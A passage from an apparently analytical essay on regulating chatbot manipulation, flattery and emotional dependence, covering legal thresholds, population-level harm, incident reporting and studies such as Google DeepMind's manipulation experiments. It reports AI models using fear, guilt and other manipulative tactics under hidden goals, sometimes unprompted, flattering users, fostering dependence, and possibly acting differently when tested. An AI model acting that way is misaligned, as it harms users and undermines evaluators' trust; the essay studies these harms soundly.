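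Warmth is harder to call a defect. In the British trial, people liked the moderately warm model best and became most attached to it. Talking to a warm model improved their mood, though less so as the weeks went by, and De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI companions eased loneliness. If a company made its chatbot colder, people would lose something they value, but they would lose little if it stopped the chatbot from pleading with them to stay. In Case C, where a company tuned a companion app to bring people back, a regulator would therefore do better to object to the hurt-sounding messages than to the friendly tone.

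Harm to the whole population is possible, but nobody has shown it. Researchers have found a modest shift in whom people want to confide in, and whether that is bad depends on how it affects their relationships. Someone who complains to ChatGPT about his boss may become better company as a result, or he may lose touch with his family.

Many people are exposed. A third of the adults in the British trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. Most had used general-purpose assistants and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship, so a law that applies only to companion apps would miss most of these users. Shi argues that regulation should cover general-purpose systems too, because people usually come to this kind of support by accident while using an assistant for something else.

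## Whether a threshold can work when harm grows smoothly

A chatbot that makes one user in a thousand dependent, or slightly sways everybody who asks it about a vote, has no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous. One argument concludes from this that thresholds in current law are bound to miss such harm. It runs as follows:

- The harm rises continuously with the effect on each person, the number of people reached and the length of time.
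- Each body of law acts only when one particular quantity, such as deaths, lost money or users, passes a line.
- So the total harm can be very large while every one of those quantities stays below its line.

Suppose an assistant has 40 million users in the EU, just under the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, and makes each of them slightly worse at deciding for themselves. Nobody dies or loses money, so neither SB 53 nor the FTC's unfairness test is likely to apply. If a rival with 40 million different users does the same, the total harm doubles but the legal position doesn't change.

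The example is plausible, but both premises are only partly true.

### Votes and margins

In Case B, the assistant wins one side about 50,000 votes (10 million people times 0.005), which moves the margin by 100,000 if they all come from the other side. That shift is enough to pass a measure that would have failed by 60,000 votes, but not one that would have failed by 2 million, even if the assistant had twice as many users.

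The assistant's influence therefore grows smoothly with its audience, but the result either changes or stays the same. Before the election, nobody knows the margin. Suppose forecasters think every margin from a 2-million-vote win to a 2-million-vote loss is equally likely. Moving the margin by 100,000 votes then has a 2.5% chance of changing the result, and moving it by 200,000 has a 5% chance, so the risk grows smoothly. A regulator can respond to that risk before the election, whereas a court that waits for a changed result will find either no harm or an enormous one.

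The claim that harm grows with time is weaker, because political influence doesn't simply build up the longer people use an assistant. In the largest study of political persuasion, only about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the eight-week trial, voters who encountered hidden arguments more often were no more persuaded than those who encountered them less often. Dependence may be different, but there is little long-term evidence on it.

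### A small shift in a large population

Someone who relies on a chatbot slightly more than last year usually isn't in any trouble, but a slight change in everyone can produce many new cases at the extreme, so small effects shouldn't be ignored. This argument comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, whose *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of the rate at which a whole population falls ill.

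Suppose reliance on chatbots follows a bell curve, and people get into serious trouble only when their reliance is at least three standard deviations above the current average. About 0.135% of people are past that point, or 675,000 out of 500 million users. Now an update increases everyone's reliance by a tenth of a standard deviation. A typical user moves from the middle of the original group to about its 54th percentile and is unlikely to notice. But the share past the danger point rises to 0.187%, which is about 258,000 more people. A shift twice as large would add about 603,000. So the number of people in serious trouble can grow smoothly even if each person has a sharp danger point.

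Drinking seems to follow this pattern. *Public mental health from an international perspective* recounts Rose's finding that a population's average alcohol consumption closely tracked its rate of problem drinking. Rose also found that an average only 15 millilitres a week lower was associated with considerably less problem drinking.

No study has shown that a chatbot has shifted a population's dependence by a tenth of a standard deviation, but the trials so far could easily have missed a shift that small. A simple trial would need about 3,100 people, half of them without a chatbot, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial that compared an AI companion with word games had 183 participants.

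Rose also warned that comparing individuals can hide a cause that everyone is exposed to. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. A researcher who compared its lung cancer patients with its healthy people would find that some people were more susceptible, but not that smoking was to blame. Similarly, many chatbot users who get into trouble had problems beforehand, but this doesn't show that the chatbot was harmless.

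The figure of 258,000 assumes that the bell curve holds at its far end and that the update affects everyone equally. If the update mostly affects people who are already isolated, a company could do more good by identifying and protecting them. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* makes the same point about disease, that concentrating on a high-risk group can be the better strategy when many cases come from it. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose himself listed disadvantages of treating everyone, including that each person has little chance of benefiting but is exposed to any side effects. Making a chatbot colder for 500 million people would have this disadvantage, because nearly all of them would lose some enjoyment without having been in danger.

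### What the law counts and adds up

A threshold can be useful even when harm grows smoothly, as speed limits show. A car at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 30, yet a limit of 30 saves lives. Regulators also limit pollution, though its damage increases with the amount. Kolber (2021) points out in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that the law can't avoid drawing such lines, and the difficulty is drawing them with enough information. He imagines having to say which of 100 women, lined up by height, are "tall" without knowing whether the purpose is to reach a shelf or play professional basketball.

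Kolber calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in conduct gradually changes the legal consequence, and "bumpy" if a tiny change in conduct can change the consequence dramatically. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is bumpy, since it covers serious injury to 51 people but not to 50. If a bumpy law draws its line in slightly the wrong place, the result can be very wrong. *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a LessWrong post, argues that bumpy rules also encourage people to crowd just below the line. For example, an AI company could split one assistant into two products with 30 million users each to stay below a limit on users.

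These are good reasons to make duties increase in steps, but they apply to tax and criminal law as much as to AI. A penalty that rises smoothly can also produce unreasonable results. At $5,000 per misleading message, a company that sent 10 million of them and harmed nobody would owe $50 billion.

The more serious fault is in what each law counts and whether it adds up small harms. Exhaust rules limit every car's emissions without requiring anyone to show whose lungs a particular car damaged. Consumer law can already add up small financial losses, but usually not loneliness or poorer judgement. SB 53 counts serious injuries but adds them up only within a single incident. The Digital Services Act counts users, however strongly or weakly the service affects them.

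Laws that select models by computing power have a similar weakness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed records from the AI Incident Database and concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with what a model can do. Many of the incidents involved systems built for a single purpose.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes expected harm over a year as a better measure for misuse such as cyberattacks. This is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the harm per success, minus the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose criminals make 10 million AI phone calls a year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and the average victim loses $30,000. The expected loss is $300 million. If the criminals would have stolen $100 million without AI, the model adds $200 million a year. Over six years,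 that is $1.2 billion, more than SB 53's property figure, though perhaps no single incident came near it.

A legislature could set a threshold on such a total even though the harm grows smoothly. Setting one for dependence or distorted beliefs would be much harder, because nobody has agreed on a unit for the harm. Even for biological weapons, where the harm is easier to define, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a figure. The law therefore needs to measure the right quantity before it sets a threshold.

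### Parfit's harmless torturers

Adding up tiny harms also needs a moral justification, since many people believe that an act can't be wrong if nobody notices its effect. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued against this. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to his own victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but each victim ends up in severe pain. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

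Parfit thought each torturer was acting just as wrongly as before. One explanation is that adding very slightly to the pain of each of a thousand people causes a large amount of pain in total. Another is that each torturer belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering. Parfit expected the second explanation to be less controversial, because it doesn't require accepting that a person can be harmed without noticing.

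An AI company has less of an excuse than any of these torturers. It makes all the small changes itself, so it can't say that its part was too small to matter.

Still, the total harm may not be all that matters. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, imagines a thousand people who each give a barely noticeable shock to a thousand victims, with no victim shocked more than once, so that a million people are mildly annoyed for eight hours. Each of the thousand causes as much total pain as one of Parfit's torturers, but McMahan thinks this is much less wrong, and that it would still be much less wrong if each had five thousand victims. He thinks it also matters how badly off the victims end up, counting what they suffer from every source.

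This distinction is useful because the cases differ in where the small effects end up. The flattered man in Case A resembles the victim whose switch one torturer turned a thousand times. In Case B, small effects on 10 million voters combine into one result that affects everyone. A shopping assistant that costs 10 million people $4 a month is closer to McMahan's million annoyed people, though refunding the money would still be worthwhile. Case C hardly involves small harms, since the 50,000 people who have become severely dependent on the companion app are each badly harmed, even though they are a small share of its users.

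McMahan also thinks it makes no moral difference whether the rest of a victim's pain comes from other torturers or from insect bites. If he is right, a company that knowingly makes lonely people more isolated can't excuse itself by saying they were already lonely. But his torturers act deliberately, and a company that had no reason to suspect the effect would be less to blame.

Parfit observed that ordinary morality developed in small communities, where serious harm usually gave someone grounds for complaint. Lawsuits also need someone with grounds for complaint. When the effects are too small or scattered for anyone to complain, a regulator has to look for them without waiting for a plaintiff.

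### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some philosophers think small harms could eventually add up to a catastrophe in the full sense. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden disaster, such as an uncontrollable AI destroying humanity, with a series of lesser disruptions, including misinformation, that gradually weaken society. Eventually a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. She compares this process to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

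Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that the harms could make one another worse, so that disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment together might do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For instance, people who depended on an assistant for emotional support might be less inclined to check what it told them about politics.

If either account is right, the harm builds up gradually and then jumps, and nobody knows where the jump will come. A test based on a single incident could miss AI's contribution. Suppose assistants slightly reduced people's trust in vaccines for ten years, and a natural epidemic then killed thousands more than it otherwise would have. SB 53 requires deaths from an incident in which a model does one of the listed things, but the incident here would be the epidemic.

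Neither philosopher shows that this is likely. Bales claims only that it is plausible enough to explore. He deliberately concentrates on how things might go wrong, and he accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far. The effects found in persuasion experiments fade, and they don't suggest that society is close to such a point. The possibility of a jump is a good reason to track these harms, but a weak reason to ban a product now.

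### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues asked whether the rules for reporting AI incidents would detect the incidents that matter. They drew up eight criteria, based on AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance, and applied them to ten incidents.

An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident, whether the law excludes the field (as it may for military uses), and whether the incident is one of a few kinds that call for immediate action, such as help with a biological weapon. The assessor then asks whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, and whether irreversible damage in one country affects others. A final criterion covers near misses. The result is "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if it only calls for sharing information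 or offering help, and "discard" otherwise.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
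| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate |
| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

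The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's part was clear. The psychological harm and the Grok images were harder to assess because no single conversation or image was serious enough on its own. At the peak, people were using Grok to make about 6,700 such images an hour. Both incidents reached "escalate" only because the criterion about shared causes let the researchers assess many small harms together.

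Even then the result depended on judgement. Neither incident reached the required severity in any one category of harm on the scale the researchers used, which had no good measure for distress, dependence or loss of dignity. Both had moderate scores in several categories, and the researchers treated the combined harm as severe, although the scale gave no way to combine scores. That seems reasonable, but they admit that another assessor could have decided otherwise. Ten incidents is also a small sample.

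Through the exercise, they found four faults in SB 53 and the EU AI Act. One is that the laws mostly require reports only after harm has happened. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a government stole a model and used it only to sway foreign voters, nobody would have to report the theft. The rule for the worst diseases is stricter, and public health officials must report even one case of smallpox.

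Another fault is that both laws assess incidents one at a time. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, by contrast, make firms combine incidents that have the same root cause.

The laws also set thresholds that are hard to use. The AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without giving developers a way to measure seriousness. SB 53 gives exact figures, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 people could fall below them. The financial rules instead use several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and losses above €100,000.

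Both laws are built around events, and for manipulation this is the fault that matters most. Gomez and colleagues call a continuing, low-level harm spread over many people a "standing condition" when it has no clear beginning or end and no single incident to isolate. Their examples are psychological harm from chatbots and cumulative manipulation. A rule triggered by an incident would never apply to such harm, and one that required a report whenever the harm existed would apply permanently and soon become meaningless.

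### The GPT-4o update as an incident

The flattering update to GPT-4o is easier to treat as an incident than most manipulation because it had one cause and began and ended on known dates in April 2025. Likewise, an explosion at a chemical plant is one incident even if it harms thousands of people slightly, some of them only years later. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, discusses the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak as disasters that reportedly did slight, unnoticed harm to many people besides those they killed.

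A company's lawyers would argue that a release isn't a single incident, because the harm happened in millions of separate conversations and what the model said depended partly on each user. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a court could accept either view. Treating the release as one incident seems better, because OpenAI made a single change and ended the problem by reversing it.

If a court agreed, the threshold might not be hard to reach. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so serious injury to one in 10 million of them would nearly be enough. Like Case A, the update would still fall outside the statute, which doesn't list flattery. It also came before the law took effect.

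SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a "substantially modified version" of a model. But each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, and OpenAI might well have regarded this change as routine. Even if OpenAI had published a report, it could have left out flattery, because the required risk summary covers catastrophic risks.

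If a model became slightly more flattering every month for two years, the change would be even harder to classify as an incident. It might harm more people than the April update did, but no particular release would be responsible.

### A tolerance for Case C

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for standing conditions, an approach they borrow from finance. A bank always expects some fraud, so it compares its losses with the usual level and takes further action when they pass an agreed limit. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

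For AI, developers and regulators would first need common definitions of harm. OpenAI publishes figures on signs of psychosis and suicidal intent, and Anthropic publishes figures on "disempowerment potential". These categories overlap, but the figures can't be added or compared. Developers would then have to measure the harm continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, as they do now. Finally, someone would have to set the limits that require a report, which could be a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a rate above a fixed level.

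In Case C, 50,000 (0.1%) of a companion app's 50 million users are severely dependent. If the tolerance were 0.05%, or 25,000 people, the company would be at twice the limit. It would have to explain why and reduce the rate, without anyone having to identify an incident or prove which message harmed which user.

A regulator would need a fixed ceiling on the rate of dependence and a count of dependent people, as well as an alarm for sudden changes. If monitoring began after the company had tuned the app to bring people back, 0.1% might look like the normal rate, and an alarm that responded only to changes would not go off. The alarm could also miss a slow increase, since a rate growing by 2% a month would double in about three years without ever jumping. And if the app grew to 100 million users while the rate stayed the same, another 50,000 people would become dependent.

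Letting the company choose the ceiling would be unwise. A bank usually loses money when fraud rises, so it has some reason to set a strict limit, but a companion app may earn more from dependent users than from others. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will in effect set their own baselines if nobody agrees on common ones. They also recognise that any severity scale involves value judgements that legitimate decision-makers should discuss.

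A legislature could decide which harms to monitor and let a regulator set the ceilings and publish its reasons. The regulator might start from how much harm the company could reasonably avoid. Suppose 0.02% of users, or 10,000 people, would become severely dependent on a version of the app without the tuning. The tuning then accounts for the other 40,000, and a ceiling near 0.02% would require the company to remove it. This ceiling is easier to defend than a general figure for how much dependence society should accept. The regulator could set a lower ceiling for children, in line with the researchers' proposal that severity should depend partly on who is affected.

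The method works less well for Case B, because few people would accept an official limit on changed votes. Officials could instead limit how often the assistant's answers about a ballot measure leave out one side's main arguments, but somebody would still have to decide which arguments count as the main ones.

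## Whether manipulation can be measured before release and traced afterwards

A limit on manipulation works only if somebody can measure the harm and connect it to a product. Rules on models need a test that developers can run before release, and a lawsuit needs evidence that the model caused what happened to the person suing. Experiments can now measure some of the harm before release, but not harm that develops slowly. After release, investigators may be able to show how many people a product harmed but not which ones.

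### Google DeepMind's experiments

The most thorough test so far comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health in each country.

The researchers randomly divided people into three groups of about equal size. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics. The second group's model also had a hidden goal, but its instructions didn't mention those tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The control group used no AI and read cards that favoured one side.

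Participants gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either exchanging at least five messages with the model or turning over the cards. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

They could then act on their views. On policy, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. On finance, they could ask to see an adviser and invest an extra $1. On health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and everyone had a compulsory debriefing.

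Akbulut and colleagues measured how far the model changes what people believe or do (efficacy) and how often it uses manipulative tactics (propensity).

They reported efficacy as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 316 people who talked to the model with manipulative instructions became much more committed to the fund they already leaned towards, and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Among people who read the cards, the figures were 99 and 489, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second (before rounding) gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

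About 49% of the people who talked to the model became more committed, 2.9 times the 17% rate among the card readers. The odds ratio is 4.76, which can make the effect sound larger than it is if readers take it to mean "4.76 times as likely".

The table gives all the odds ratios. In each cell, the first figure is for the model instructed to manipulate and the second is for the model without those instructions. A dagger marks a result whose margin of error includes 1.

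| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Gave up or risked money | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

The model changed beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did, but its effect on behaviour was smaller. In finance, 62% of people who talked to the manipulative version risked some of their extra $1, compared with 52% of the card readers.

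The results on health were weak. Only one of the eight ratios clearly favours the model, and one clearly favours the cards. People found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it less engaging there.

They also point out that the health cards, which posed as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. About 58% of their readers strengthened their view, compared with 17% of those who read the finance cards. After talking to the manipulative model, 59% strengthened their view on health and 49% did on finance. On this measure, the model beat the cards by more on finance mostly because the finance cards were less persuasive. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by writing more persuasive cards, so a regulator would have to specify the comparison as well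 as the pass mark. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends comparing people who use a model with people who have ordinary tools such as a search engine, which would be harder to rig.

A model that passes a test in one country may also fail it in another. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants strengthened their views on policy and health less often than British or American participants did, but were more willing to act on those views.

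### Counting manipulative tactics

To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and maligning an outside group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was not.

The second figure is more worrying because nobody had asked the model to manipulate, though it had a hidden goal, which an ordinary assistant normally doesn't. In separate simulated conversations, a model whose only instruction was to help the other party decide used the tactics in 1.9% of its replies.

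Using the tactics more often did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On policy topics, the version that used them more than three times as often was about as persuasive as the other version. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while maligning outsiders and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with larger ones. These are only correlations, and the model may, for example, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

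Propensity did not predict efficacy, so a developer can't rely on counting manipulative tactics in transcripts to estimate the harm. That would have been easier than recruiting thousands of people.

The efficacy measure also counts every changed mind, including those changed by a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". On policy, the version that rarely used manipulative tactics did about as well, so much of the persuasion there was probably ordinary argument. The study measured how much the model persuaded people and how often it tried to manipulate them, but not how much of the persuasion was due to manipulation, which is the figure a law against manipulation would need.

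Even the count of manipulative tactics is uncertain. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on harder ones. Experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would produce (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they agreed with laypeople slightly less than chance would produce. If a regulator allowed manipulative tactics in up to 10% of replies, a model that scored 8.8% might pass or fail depending on who labelled the replies.

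### Simulated people

Recruiting 10,000 people for every new model is expensive, so many researchers use a second model to simulate the person. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes one test with people and one with a simulated voter. In the first, 8,913 people discussed subjects such as nuclear power with models that tried to change their initial view. Any movement in the intended direction on a ten-point scale counted as success. The nine models in the results succeeded in 41% to 63% of conversations. In the second test, OpenAI's o4-mini simulated the voter, and success rates ranged from 49% to 94%.

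The lab proposed a warning line at 60%, above which a model would need a safety review and tighter restrictions. It concluded that most models were already in the warning zone. But only one of the nine, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, exceeded the line with human participants. Most of the others exceeded it only when persuading o4-mini. The lab also defined a "red line" for severe mass manipulation, but said it couldn't test for this in a single short session.

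*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the report with ten newer models. These changed attitudes 82% to 99% of the time and votes 65% to 94% of the time, which put all of them in the warning zone. However, the new tests involved no people.

In another part of the update, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to resist persuasion. The average shift that eight other models could produce in it fell by 62%, although those eight models had not changed. A high score against a simulated voter may therefore mean only that the voter is easy to persuade.

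Simulated voters also can't be relied on to rank the persuaders correctly. GPT-4o came eighth out of nine with people, but second out of ten with o4-mini as the simulated voter. Shanghai AI Lab still thought the broad trend was similar for people and models, and hoped that researchers could correct for the difference. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), replacing one simulated target with another also changed the ranking of the persuaders.

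*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested how well six models could imitate 391 British people who had read Reddit comments on three discussion topics. The simulated people changed their views more often than the real ones did, but by less, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. The models did better when given each person's real starting view, and five of the six then showed no consistent bias in one direction.

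Simulation can also work well for simpler questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison across 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predicted average effects correlated closely with the actual effects (about 0.85 to 0.94). So a developer might reasonably use simulated people to choose which version of a model to test on real people.

But an average is of little use in Case C, where a companion app makes one user in a thousand severely dependent. A simulated user can reproduce what such a person might type, but it has no savings or friends to lose and can't show what months of conversation would do to that person. Even tests of shorter conversations often have no link to how real people behaved, and according to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), this is true of most manipulation benchmarks.

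Before a release, it is useful to test whether a model will try to manipulate people at all. This is easier than testing whether it would succeed, because it doesn't require a realistic victim. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things, while Gemini 3 Pro had become worse.

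One test isn't enough to measure manipulation either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, such as selling a defective product, bargaining over tokens and sorting somebody's email. The models' rankings in five of the settings were almost unrelated, averaging 0.055 on a scale where 1 means two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. For example, the most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in sales.

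With only six models, any single comparison between two settings could be due to chance, but the comparisons on average show no sign of a general tendency to manipulate that one test could detect. Zaman and colleagues also didn't measure whether the models recognised they were being tested, so the models might behave differently with real customers.

### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

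Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree about how much to rely on tests like these. Google DeepMind tests for manipulation before release, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among four areas of possible severe risk. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour in advance, and that an attempt to manipulate someone can be harmful even if it fails.

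OpenAI holds that monitoring after release is the better way to deal with many of these risks, such as influence operations. It monitors with automated classifiers, human reviewers and investigations. Its published reasoning is brief, but its view has a good case behind it. A propaganda campaign relies on accounts, money and coordination as well as a model, and a laboratory test covers only the model. Customers can also change a model's instructions after the test. OpenAI treats the result of a single test as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it.

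Google DeepMind's own caveats partly support OpenAI. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that behaviour in the study does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The researchers couldn't ethically cause serious harm, and they didn't test companionship, romance or mental health, the areas that Cases A and C fall under.

Group size is another limit. Suppose again that the tuning in Case C raises the rate of severe dependence from 0.02% of users to 0.1%. A trial would need roughly 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would have to run for months. It would need about three times as many people as Google DeepMind recruited for all nine experiments, but only a tiny share of the app's 50 million users. The company could keep a random 15,000 users on the old version and compare them with users on the new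 one.

OpenAI is right that some manipulation will show up only after release, but that isn't a good reason to do little beforehand. Monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, and a company can't monitor a model that people download and run privately. A test before release can at least catch a model that manipulates readily when asked, or without being asked. A company that relies on monitoring should also have to publish what it finds, because outsiders can't repeat a search of private conversations the way they can repeat a laboratory experiment.

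### What would have happened without the AI

Monitoring can show that a heavy user of a chatbot lost his savings, but a court will also want to know whether he would have lost them anyway. The man in Case A may have been chasing discoveries for years before a chatbot told him he was a genius, and nobody can observe what he would have done without the chatbot.

He may not be a good witness either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports shopping experiments in which participants' accuracy at detecting a chatbot's sales persuasion was only 17.9%, and fell to 9.5% when the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing. Most of those who had decided to keep the book they chose still kept it after the researchers explained the persuasion. Asking them can't establish whether they really liked the book or were defending a choice they had already made.

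A randomised experiment avoids this problem by comparing groups. In Google DeepMind's finance experiments, 316 of the 644 people who talked to the manipulative model became much more committed to their fund. If they had behaved like the card readers, about 108 would have done so. The excess of about 208 people is roughly two-thirds of the 316. Statisticians call this share the attributable fraction, and calculate it as the rate with the product minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with it.

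The calculation doesn't show who the 208 people are. The figure also depends on the comparison, since these people might have behaved differently again if they had read nothing. And 208 is a net figure, so if the model put off some people who would otherwise have committed to the fund, it persuaded more than 208 others.

In Case C, if 10,000 of the 50,000 dependent users would have become dependent without the tuning, the attributable fraction is 80%. In Case B, if 5 million of the 10 million voters would have supported the ballot measure anyway and the assistant raises this to 5.05 million, the fraction is about 1%. That increase might decide the election, but any given supporter would almost certainly have supported the measure without the assistant.

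American plaintiffs usually have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. If a court accepted group figures as evidence about one person, it would be enough to show that the product caused more than 50% of cases, which means that it more than doubled the rate. A dependent user in Case C could then win, although a fifth of the users who made the same claim would have become dependent anyway. But if 30,000 of the 50,000 dependent users would have become dependent anyway, the fraction caused by the product would be 40%, and all 50,000 could lose even though the tuning had harmed 20,000 of them.

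A regulator has less trouble with this than a court hearing one person's claim. It can order the company to remove the tuning, or base a fine on 20,000 injuries, without identifying the people injured. For an individual plaintiff, the average is only a starting point, and the details of the case may matter more. The man in Case A would have a stronger claim if he had never invested before, had asked the chatbot whether to withdraw his savings, and had withdrawn them an hour after it said yes.

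### Who holds the conversations

Those details are in the conversation records, which the company that runs the chatbot usually holds. If an app licenses its model from a developer, the app's operator may hold the full history while the developer sees only part of it or none. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, they may have the only record.

Users can normally read their own conversations, so the man in Case A can print out what the chatbot told him. He usually can't see the hidden instructions it was following or whether the company had put him in a test group for a more flattering version, and he can't see whether thousands of other people received the same encouragement. He would have to ask a court to make the company hand over that material, and ask before the company deleted it.

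Regulators can demand records too, as the FTC did with its orders and subpoenas to chatbot companies, but they need some idea of what to ask for. Outside researchers have less access. The EU gives vetted researchers a right to data from the largest services, but that right is largely untested for private chats. Otherwise, researchers mostly depend on volunteers and on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI used its own definitions to estimate how many users were emotionally attached to ChatGPT, as Anthropic did to look for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and outsiders couldn't check either company's records.

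Software on the user's side could provide some independent evidence of manipulation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a program in which an animated dog warns people when a chatbot seems to be manipulating them. The program uses a freely downloadable model separate from the chatbot, so people might eventually be able to use it without sending their conversations to another company. In a trial with 150 people, noticing manipulation and resisting it did not always go together. The warnings might therefore be more useful as a record of what the chatbot did than as protection against it.

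Regulators could get much of what they need without reading anyone's private messages. They could require companies to record which version of a model each user had, what instructions it was following and which test group the user was in. An outside auditor could then run an agreed classifier over the conversations on the company's computers and take away only the totals for each group. Requiring companies to keep every conversation for years would give plaintiffs more evidence, but it would also create a huge store of confessions and medical worries for someone to steal. The records of versions and test groups contain very little private information, and without them even a complete set of conversations would be poor evidence of what a particular change had caused.
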